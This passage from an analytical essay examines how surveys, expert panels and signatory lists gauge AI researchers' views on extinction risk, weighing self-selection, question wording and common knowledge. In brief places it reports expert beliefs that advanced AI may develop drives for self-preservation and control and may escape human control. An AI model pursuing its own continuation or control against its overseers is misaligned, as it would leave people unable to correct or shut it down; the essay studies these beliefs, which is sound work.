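This makes it very unlikely that campaigners produced the result by flooding the survey. It doesn't fully rule out the opposite problem, that people who find the subject silly didn't respond. Some of them may also have thought about it very little. If they recognised AI Impacts and deleted the email, they are missing from the group that had hardly thought about the subject as well as from the total.

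Grace has some evidence that few people decided whether to respond based on who sent the invitation. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about extinction. Each combination got a response rate of 8 or 9 per cent before reminders. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other things at the same time.

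In 2024 Grace included a link that let people say why they were declining. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions. One reason was that the research might help campaigns to slow AI down. Grace suggests that such motives might account for about 10 per cent of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high. If 10 per cent of the non-respondents in 2023 had stayed away because they thought the risk negligible, and the others resembled the respondents, the 58 per cent would fall to 53. But twelve self-selected replies can't establish the 10 per cent figure, and some people who say they have no time may mean that they don't want to spend time on this survey.

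Murphy and colleagues, who run a panel of AI experts, provide a rare measurement of how strongly a trait linked to opinion can affect who takes part. They checked how many of the people they invited had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into reducing extinction risk. People with these ties made up 14 per cent of those invited but 28 per cent of those who responded, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as people without them. Some of the difference may come from the panel letting members recommend other experts.

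A gap that large between worried and unworried researchers in the AI Impacts survey would reduce the 58 per cent to about 37. The gap was probably smaller, because panel members commit to many months, which suits enthusiasts, while AI Impacts asked for 16 minutes and hid the topic. The true share could still easily be some way below 58 per cent, and Grace's checks are not precise enough to show that it is above half. But they make it very unlikely that only one researcher in ten sees a danger.

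### Why a list can't be checked in the same way

People invited to sign the extinction statement saw the statement itself, so they knew exactly which opinion they were being asked to endorse. Those who disagreed had no way to take part. This makes *k* infinite in the formula above, so no correction can recover the true share.

None of Grace's checks would establish whether the signers of the Center for AI Safety's statement represent the field's opinion. Even if the signers matched the whole field perfectly in age, country, employer and citations, the list would still leave out everyone who disagreed, because they would not have signed. Looking at signers who had hardly thought about the subject would fail for the same reason.

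Assuming the worst case, that people who didn't respond could hold any view, is far too pessimistic for a survey with a neutral invitation, but it is right for a list of signatures. Judging only by the AI scientists who signed, the share of authors at the six venues who agree with the statement could be anywhere from less than 2 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

### Economists who answer under their own names

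Organisers can report the views of famous experts and also show how many people they asked. The Clark Center, at the University of Chicago's business school, keeps a standing panel of leading American economists. It regularly sends them a short statement about policy, and they reply on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle. The Center publishes each economist's answer with their name and shows who didn't answer.

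The panel is a fixed list because the Center chooses its members before anyone knows what the next statement will be. If nine in ten members answer, the share of the whole panel that holds a given view must fall within a range of ten percentage points, however the remaining members would have answered.

A panel like this for AI would have settled several questions that the extinction statement left open. Hinton, LeCun, Ng and Sutton would all have received the same sentence on the same day, and readers could have seen whether Sutton disagreed, was unsure or preferred not to say. But somebody has to pick the members, and a panel of prominent researchers may not think like the rest of the field. Members who answer in public also face some of the same pressures as signers.

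### How LEAP recruits its experts

The panel that Murphy and colleagues run, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), applies a similar idea to forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and surveys the members roughly once a month. It wanted the people whom a government would be most likely to consult, so it drew up lists by rule:

- computer scientists who are among the most cited in AI or wrote top-rated conference papers;
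- economists who study AI, along with members of the Clark Center's panel;
- people who helped build leading AI models or work at well-funded AI companies;
- researchers at institutions that work on AI policy.

The organisers also invited everyone on *Time* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI for 2023 and 2024. The first lists didn't yield enough members, so the organisers extended them, and people already invited recommended another 172 experts. These experts had to meet one of the original rules or have enough academic citations.

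Of the 4,013 people on the extended lists, 280 (about 7 per cent) took part. Including the others who joined, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Each member gets $2,000 for a full year. Accurate forecasts can also earn prizes, which gives members a reason to report what they really expect.

The organisers knew a good deal about the people they had invited, so they could correct for some of the differences in who joined. They gave more weight to types of people who were underrepresented among the respondents and less to types who were overrepresented. For example, each person affiliated with effective altruism counts as about half a person (14 / 28), and everyone else counts as about 1.2 (86 / 72).

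Suppose 80 per cent of affiliated respondents and 40 per cent of the others held some view. The unweighted result would be 51 per cent and the weighted result 46 per cent. Murphy and colleagues found that weighting made no substantial difference to the panel's actual forecasts. This is reassuring, but weighting assumes that affiliated people who joined think like affiliated people who didn't, and that the same is true of everyone else.

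Weighting also does little to correct for a group that rarely responds. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18 per cent of the people invited but 8 per cent of those who responded. The organisers can count each respondent from these laboratories about twice, but they can't learn what their more secretive colleagues would have said.

LEAP can question the same people again, which is an advantage over any single survey, but it also has to keep them taking part. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23 per cent between the first and second rounds, then by only 4 per cent between the second and third. LEAP was still running in 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported a ninth round, held in May and June, on catastrophic risks.

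### One sentence in ten seconds

A survey by a group of philosophers and social scientists comes closest to a petition that also lets people disagree. In June 2023 they invited 20,085 scientists to rate one statement on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024, *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*). The statement was that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes Covid-19, and the survey took about ten seconds.

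A coordinator at each university emailed the survey to colleagues there, since people are more likely to open a message from their own institution than one from a stranger. Answering takes ten seconds, which is little to ask even of a busy researcher. The pilot involved 30 institutions. The Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation (C-SCOPE), which now runs the network, says on its website that more than 80 have provisionally agreed to take part between 2024 and 2027. Answers are anonymous, so the survey shows how people responded to a single sentence and how many were asked, but not who they were.

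Surveyors could send AI researchers the 22-word extinction statement through coordinators at a network of universities. This would miss most people at AI companies, which would need their own coordinators. Managers there might not welcome a poll asking staff whether their company's product could end civilisation.

The wording would need testing first. In Argentina, only 78 per cent of the scientists surveyed agreed with the statement about Covid-19, which was surprisingly low for something that hardly any scientist doubts. Vickers and colleagues suspected that the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" was the cause. Many Argentine scientists take courses in the philosophy of science, and the local coordinator had introduced herself as a philosopher, so some may have thought she was testing their caution about certainty.

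In December 2023 the team emailed 577 Argentine scientists a version saying that scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes Covid-19. Of the 143 who replied, 142 agreed and one was neutral. The two emails may have drawn replies from different kinds of people, but that is unlikely to explain why agreement rose from 78 to 99 per cent. A few words in the first version had made scientists who almost all agreed look divided, and the question was far easier than whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

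## What AI researchers answer when surveyed

Two surveys of AI researchers produced very different results. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58 per cent of respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. In the 2024 UCL survey, only 3.4 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. These results are compatible because the first question was about how likely such an outcome is, and the second was about what worried respondents most.

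### A median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16

AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also answered one of the three versions of the direct question about extinction. The table gives the results that Grace and colleagues published.

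| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

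"Disempowerment" here means that humanity survives but permanently loses most of its power. None of the figures is therefore an estimate of extinction alone.

The means are higher than the medians because some people gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. Their median is 5 per cent and their mean is 16.3 per cent, close to the real results for the second question in the table. A journalist could accurately report that AI researchers see either a one-in-twenty or a one-in-six chance of disaster. The median is the better guide to a typical respondent, but it doesn't show how much respondents disagree. On that second question, the middle half of the answers covered a range of 19 percentage points.

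Among respondents, 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. Most of the pessimists thought there was at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely good outcome.

The publicity around the extinction statement had no obvious effect on researchers' answers. AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey before the statement and its 2023 survey a few months after it. Between the two surveys, the mean probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent, while the mean answer to the direct question about extinction or disempowerment hardly changed.

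AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. On 30 July 2025, Katja Grace wrote in a reply to the online forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results "should be out soon". They do not seem to have appeared since, so the 2023 figures are still the latest in the series.

### How much the wording matters

Respondents asked about losing control of AI gave a higher mean probability of extinction or disempowerment (19.4 per cent) than those asked about "future AI advances" (16.2 per cent). But loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. With random groups of this size, chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a hundred. Perhaps respondents found a specific cause easier to imagine than "future AI advances".

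The medians make this effect look bigger than it was. The median was 5 per cent for the general question and twice that for the question about control, but people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps to 10 as soon as half of them say 10 or more. The share who did so was 47 per cent for the general question and 51 per cent for the question about control, a difference of four percentage points.

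The first row of the table is also odd. Everyone answered that question, and assuming that superhuman machines will exist should, if anything, have raised their estimates. But the mean was 9 per cent, well below the means for the three direct questions. Respondents had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, which may have left less for the worst one.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but the wording of a question affects their answers too. Respondents expected an even chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, and of machines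 being able to take over all occupations by 2116, 69 years later, though the two events are nearly the same.

A median of 5 per cent is therefore best understood as "unlikely, but too likely to ignore". The survey can't show whether researchers believe the risk is 5 per cent rather than 2 or 10 per cent.

Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a median probability of 2 per cent to an extremely bad outcome from AI. In a 2022 forecasting project, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median among "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, was 0.38 per cent. The gap matters because AI researchers have no particular skill at forecasting, although they know more about AI than superforecasters do.

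### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They assigned each of 3,718 written answers to up to three categories.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
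| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environment | 1.3% |

They concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" and worry about how people will use it. They also offered the 3 per cent figure as a corrective to the media's attention to extinction.

The 3.4 per cent figure for extinction is a weaker corrective than it looks, because no worry on the list reached 11 per cent. If it showed that researchers don't take extinction seriously, the same reasoning would imply that they don't take privacy, inequality or the environment seriously either. The question allowed only one answer, and a worry can be common and serious even if few people rank it first.

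The categories also split up related fears. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group was worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Three smaller categories, "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment", might belong with these two. All five add up to 12 per cent, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. Even with all five included, about seven in eight researchers named something else.

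One researcher can easily give both of the answers that seem to conflict. She might think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity and a 90 per cent chance that it will fill the next election campaign with convincing lies. She would then tell UCL that fake news worries her most, and tell AI Impacts that the probability of extinction is 5 per cent. If every researcher were like her, UCL would report that none of them had extinction as their main worry, even though AI Impacts would report that all of them saw at least a 5 per cent chance of it.

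A researcher can believe there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still put fake news first. With 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths, but people don't usually worry in proportion to expected deaths. They worry more about harms that are close, probable and already visible. However, she may not hold her estimate firmly. If a change of format can nearly halve the average answer, some of the people who typed 5 probably meant little more than that they couldn't rule extinction out.

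The AI Impacts respondents showed the same pattern. The team asked about half of them how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information came top, with 86 per cent saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. For AI helping dangerous groups to make weapons such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73 per cent. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh in the published ranking. The two groups might well have given similar answers if they had been offered the same list of choices.

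In the UCL survey, 87 per cent of AI researchers thought the benefits of AI in general outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group of AI scientists, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

Some of the remaining difference probably comes from who took part, since UCL invited a wider range of researchers. Expectations mattered too, as about 5 per cent of those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as humans at most things) was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't. The survey took place in the summer of 2024, and AI has become far more capable since.

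### Concerned about risks that they call overstated

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. Of these experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated.

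These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent of the experts must have agreed with both statements. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent and often reads about people who put it at 50 per cent can reasonably think that it deserves concern and that others exaggerate it. Schneier, who signed the extinction statement while thinking that AI posed no risk of extinction, might have agreed with both statements.

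About a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, whom Field had recruited mainly through a fellowship programme on AI risk. Removing them makes little difference to the first result, because even if all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned, the share among the others would still be about 75 per cent. A bigger problem is that people who find the subject silly may not have answered.

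Many of the experts knew little about the arguments that AI is dangerous. Field asked how familiar they were with four ideas from AI safety and counted how many had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

| Idea | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
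| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with very different goals to adopt the same subgoals, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Instrumental convergence matters most here because it underlies the fear that an AI with a harmless goal could adopt a harmful subgoal. Only 21 per cent of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well, a figure the paper's abstract mistakenly gives as the share who had heard of it. Yet 51 per cent expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many experts accepted the conclusion without knowing the concept well.

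Experts who knew the ideas behind AI safety tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety research rather than from disagreeing with it.

The evidence for this is limited. Only about 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so 15 per cent of them is about four people, and some of the 25 were safety researchers. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated. People who were already worried could also have had more reason to read about safety. AI Impacts found a similar link. Among respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome more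 than a 10 per cent chance, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought about them only a little. Grace and colleagues pointed out that worry may have prompted the thinking.

Part of Field's own study counts against the idea that sceptics just need better information. Each participant read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the same statements again. Their opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but if scepticism came mainly from ignorance, opinions should have shifted a little more.

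### Ten per cent of humanity is not extinction

The most recent detailed forecasts come from LEAP, the standing panel of AI experts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

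| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, but more than 7 billion could survive it. Sudden extinction would also count as such a catastrophe, so its probability can't be higher than the catastrophe's. An expert who answered 10 per cent might put the probability of extinction at 9 per cent or 0.1 per cent. It would be wrong to report that experts see a 10 per cent chance of extinction, because the figure includes catastrophes that most people survive and applies only if progress is rapid. Someone who gave both median answers and thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the overall probability of such a catastrophe at 6 per cent.

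The numbers from LEAP and the AI Impacts survey are of a similar size, but they cover different outcomes. If AI took over and left nearly everyone alive, respondents to the AI Impacts survey could count that as disempowerment, but LEAP's experts could not count it as a catastrophe.

LEAP's experts also estimated the chance of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause, including pandemics and nuclear war. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow.

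### Polls that used the statement's own words

None of these surveys asked whether people agreed with the extinction statement. Three other polls did, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares them.

| Who answered | When | Number | Agreed with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voters, in a YouGov poll | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
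| Audience at a Harvard talk, before it began | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |

The AI Policy Institute commissioned the poll of voters, and the Harvard Undergraduate Association ran the survey of students. Nate Soares gave the talk, which was about his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

No published survey appears to have asked a sample of AI researchers whether they agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement, though the Center released it more than three years ago as evidence of what experts think. Pollsters have asked the public and undergraduates. Kestin and Soares compared their audience's estimates of the risk with those of the AI Impacts respondents, but they could compare its agreement with the statement only with that of voters and students.

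Agreement with the statement is a poor guide to someone's estimate of the risk. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the Harvard audience agreed with the statement, but only 57 per cent put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40 per cent or higher. So at least 36 per cent of the audience agreed but gave a lower figure.

### How far self-selection can move a number

The audience's median estimate before the talk was 50 per cent, ten times the median in the AI Impacts survey, from which Kestin and Soares took their question almost word for word. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed attendees, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median was 25 per cent, and their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

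| Group | Median | How it differed from the AI Impacts survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, October 2023 | 5% | |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 25% | Asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100; people who work on these risks |
| Harvard audience, March 2026 | 50% | Told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded; chose from seven ranges; mostly not AI researchers |

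Self-selection probably accounts for much of the difference. People who think AI is harmless rarely work on preventing it from causing human extinction, and few of them would attend an evening talk arguing that it will. The groups also differed in what they knew and what the organisers asked them. The instruction to assume that nobody would restrain the companies may have raised the Harvard estimates considerably. AI also advanced a great deal between 2023 and 2026, so opinion in general may have shifted. LEAP's forecasts suggest that time alone can't explain a figure of 50 per cent. The median expert that spring gave only 10 per cent even assuming rapid progress, although for a different kind of disaster.

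The answers on the statement itself roughly show how strong the selection was. Before the talk, the audience agreed by about 13 to 1 (93 to 7), while voters had agreed by about 2.3 to 1. If public opinion hadn't changed by 2026 and nothing else differed, people who agreed were about six times as likely to end up in that audience as people who didn't. If the comparison is with Harvard's undergraduates instead of voters, they were 20 times as likely. These are rough upper estimates, because any real growth in concern would inflate them.

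If people in the 58 per cent had been six times as likely as others to answer the AI Impacts survey, the corrected figure would be about 19 per cent. The bias was almost certainly much smaller, because the survey's invitation was vague, while the book's audience knew from its title exactly what they would hear.

The talk itself also raised the median estimate, to 70 per cent, and agreement with the statement, to 96 per cent. The mean estimate rose by only about six points, so the larger rise in the median is partly a result of the wide answer ranges. People new to the subject changed their answers most. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

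### Which reading of the statement the surveys support

On the strong reading, preventing extinction should come before almost everything else. If most researchers believed that, many would presumably want AI to slow down. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Fifty-five per cent also attributed concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

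Researchers' opinions may have changed since the AI Impacts survey three years earlier. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If the two surveys reached similar people, opinion has moved a long way, but it may hardly have moved if the new survey mostly attracted researchers who were already worried. Majority support for slowing down would not show that researchers are more concerned about extinction than anything else, since people also want a slower pace because of jobs or misinformation.

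The evidence on the middle reading, that AI deserves about as much effort as pandemics or nuclear war, is mixed. LEAP's experts attributed a large part of all catastrophic risk to AI even if progress is slow, which gives this reading some support. In the earlier example, expected deaths from AI matched those from pandemics at 0.5 per cent, and the AI Impacts median is ten times that, at 5 per cent. But 64 per cent of the computational linguistics researchers surveyed by Michael and colleagues in 2022 rejected the claim that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In the AI Impacts survey, 54 per cent of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

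The weak reading requires only that extinction is likely enough for countries to work on preventing it. Most AI Impacts respondents gave a probability high enough to meet this test, and some who answered 1 or 2 per cent would probably agree too. In the same survey, 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016, though its definition of safety research covered far more than extinction. Allowing for the people who didn't answer, a large minority of AI researchers, and quite possibly a majority, would agree with the extinction statement if they read it this way.

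## What a signatory list can show that a survey cannot

Surveys are much better than signatures for estimating how many AI researchers worry about extinction, but their respondents are usually anonymous. AI Impacts could report that its highly cited respondents were about as worried as the rest, but it couldn't say who they were. Because a signatory list gives names, one headed by Hinton and Bengio can answer the claim that no serious AI researcher takes the danger seriously.

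### Refuting "no serious researcher worries about this"

An existence claim is a claim that at least some people of a given kind hold a view, with no claim about how many. The extinction statement supports one in three steps:

1. Hinton, Bengio and Russell are serious AI researchers.
2. At least one of them understood the sentence and meant it when he signed.
3. Anyone who understood the sentence and meant it thinks extinction from AI is possible enough to deserve preventive work.

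It follows that at least one serious AI researcher thinks so.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The third is only the weak reading of the sentence. Schneier says he hadn't focused on the word "extinction", so he isn't a counterexample.

The second premise is well supported even if each signature is weak evidence. In the earlier model, a signature raised the chance that someone believed in the danger from 50 to 67 per cent. If ten eminent people signed for unrelated reasons, the chance that none of them believed in it would be (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000. If they were so alike that their signatures counted as only three independent ones, the chance would still be one in 27. Hinton and Bengio have also given their own estimates of the danger, so their signatures are not the only evidence of what they believe.

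The conclusion would hold whether the field had 20,000 researchers or 200,000, even if all those who did not sign thought the idea absurd.

The argument does not show that most researchers worry. In a field of 20,000, a majority would be more than 10,000 people, and the list has about 310 AI scientists. To reach that conclusion, the argument needs a fourth premise, that the rest of the field thinks as the signers do, and the list contains no evidence for that.

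A few names can also refute the sweeping claim that only people in Silicon Valley and at Western universities worry about extinction. The first 50 names on the Center for AI Safety's list include two researchers at Tsinghua University, one at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one at another institute in Beijing and the chief of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence.

Hassabis would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI, but he later said he signed because he thought it important to show that some credible people rejected the idea that there was no risk at all. If someone said that LeCun saw no need for a debate about safety, people could now reply that Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis did.

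Ng's letter of June 2023 cites the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning, who had said that the AI community had a large, quiet majority who were busy building useful software and didn't share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd". Manning could be right about the majority and Hassabis about the eminent minority, so neither claim refutes the other.

It is also easy to show that some experts hold a view. The Great Barrington Declaration had 21 highly cited scientists among its original signers, and many ideas that turn out to be wrong have eminent supporters. A few distinguished names are a reason to hear an argument out, but they add little once everyone has agreed to do so.

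### Asking signers what they meant

Lila Ibrahim signed the statement in 2023 as Google DeepMind's chief operating officer. In August 2026 Fortune asked her how likely she thought extinction was, and she answered, "It's not zero" (Royle 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). She said anything more precise would be a guess, but she still thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk.

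Hassabis had given a similar answer in The Guardian's *The great debate* in October 2023. He said he obviously wasn't in the pessimistic camp, or he wouldn't be working on AI, but he wasn't among those who saw nothing to worry about either. Both answers fit the weak reading of the sentence and don't support the claim that these two signers thought extinction likely.

A signatory list gives names, so a reader can look up a signer's record, ask for their reasons and compare what they do later with what they signed. A reader can't do this with anonymous survey respondents. Ng, for example, respected some of the signers and so looked for people who could explain the danger.

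Readers can also follow a signer from one text to the next. Pacing the Frontier, the July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, lists 20 prominent signers at the top of its page. Five of them are also among the first 50 names on the extinction statement: Dario Amodei, Anca Dragan, John Schulman, Dawn Song and Wojciech Zaremba. These five endorsed a general priority in 2023, then made a specific request in 2026, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signers weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. Two anonymous surveys could show that average opinion had shifted, but not which people had changed their minds.

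Of the 1,171 people who had signed by the later count, 76 (about 6 per cent) attached a personal comment. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, feared that society might not be ready for the speed of progress, and Christian Ryan of Anthropic thought the liberties of the free world depended on American support for the effort. Their reasons differ, and a reader can assess each one. But most signers gave no reasons, and readers can't ask the anonymous ones for theirs.

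People may soften their opinions when their names are attached, and an anonymous survey gives them less reason to do so. Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation thread, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces in part, that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. If he was right, Ibrahim's and Hassabis's measured answers may understate their worry.

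A survey that names its respondents, like the Clark Center's panel of economists, has these advantages too, because they come from publishing names. Its readers can also question the people who disagreed.

### Why people keep quiet about a worry they share

Ana and Ben work in the same AI department, and each privately worries about extinction. Each would like to raise it at a staff meeting, but only with support. Say that speaking up is worth 2 to each of them if both do it, costs 4 in embarrassment if only one does, and that staying silent is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the other will speak up too, speaking is worthwhile when

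2*p* > 4(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* has to be above two-thirds.

At first Ana thinks only one colleague in five shares her worry, so she stays silent. Ben reasons the same way. Each takes the other's silence as a sign that nobody would back them up.

Then a survey reports that 58 per cent of researchers share the worry. Ana learns a good deal about the field from this, but not enough about Ben. If she takes 58 per cent as the chance that he shares the worry, that is still below two-thirds.

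Suppose instead that a friend tells each of them, in confidence, that the other is worried. Ana now knows that Ben is worried, but she doesn't know that he knows the same about her. She still expects him to keep quiet, so she keeps quiet too. Ben keeps quiet for the same reason.

If Ana and Ben both sign a public statement, Ana sees Ben's name. She also knows that he can see hers and that he knows she has seen his. Their worry is now common knowledge, so each can reasonably expect support. They could still both stay silent if each expected the other to, but silence is no longer the only sensible choice.

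An outsider should learn much less from this than the sudden change suggests. In the earlier example, one researcher's sincere belief had a likelihood ratio of 1.25 in favour of the danger being real. Even if Ana and Ben had reached their views separately, their two beliefs would have a combined ratio of only 1.25², or about 1.6, however publicly they expressed them. Someone who hears no warnings at one meeting and two at the next may think that the evidence about AI has become more worrying, when the only change is that speaking up has become easier.

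The outsider can still correct one mistake. Anyone who had taken the department's silence to mean that nobody was worried now knows better.

Competing companies face a larger version of the same problem. Pacing the Frontier argues that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. A chief executive who would slow down if the others did has little use for an anonymous poll, because the decision depends on what a few particular rivals will do.

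### What people said after May 2023

Officials responded to the statement quickly. Sunak responded publicly, the European Commission president quoted it in full, and the British government announced an international summit on AI safety in June 2023, about a week after the statement's release. The Guardian's article, published a week before the summit, mentioned Hassabis's signature before turning to the meeting at Bletchley Park, and presented concerns like those in the statement as a key reason for the meeting.

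It is hard to know how much of this the statement caused. Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the release, and the government's account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. The pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google had also been in the news that spring. The clearest effect is on wording, since the Commission's president used the statement's own sentence. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of potentially catastrophic harm from AI but did not mention extinction.

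Researchers' private opinions about extinction hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, as we would expect if the statement mainly affected what people were willing to say. But nobody seems to have measured how often researchers raised the subject before and after the statement, so the evidence that it made them more willing to speak comes mostly from the organisers and from individual stories.

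The statement didn't make these worries widely known to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, after millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction. Hinton and others had been giving such odds for years. The 22-word statement contained no number, but Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had now put the odds at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Axios also noted that people understood the number differently. Inside a laboratory it can be shorthand for great uncertainty, but others may take it literally, and nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

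The episode that set off the panic is a better example than anything from 2023 of how one person speaking out can free others to do the same. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) says the difference this time was that important people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Within two days of Coxon's first post, Zeteo had collected warnings from nine experts and reported that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had joined in.

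AI can't have become much more dangerous in those two days. The speakers had presumably held their views for some time and now expected less trouble for airing them. A reader who already knew those views should not have become more worried just because so many people voiced them at once. Although the chief executives signed the 2023 statement, it apparently had not made it easy for their staff to speak this bluntly.

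### Callard's objection to petitions

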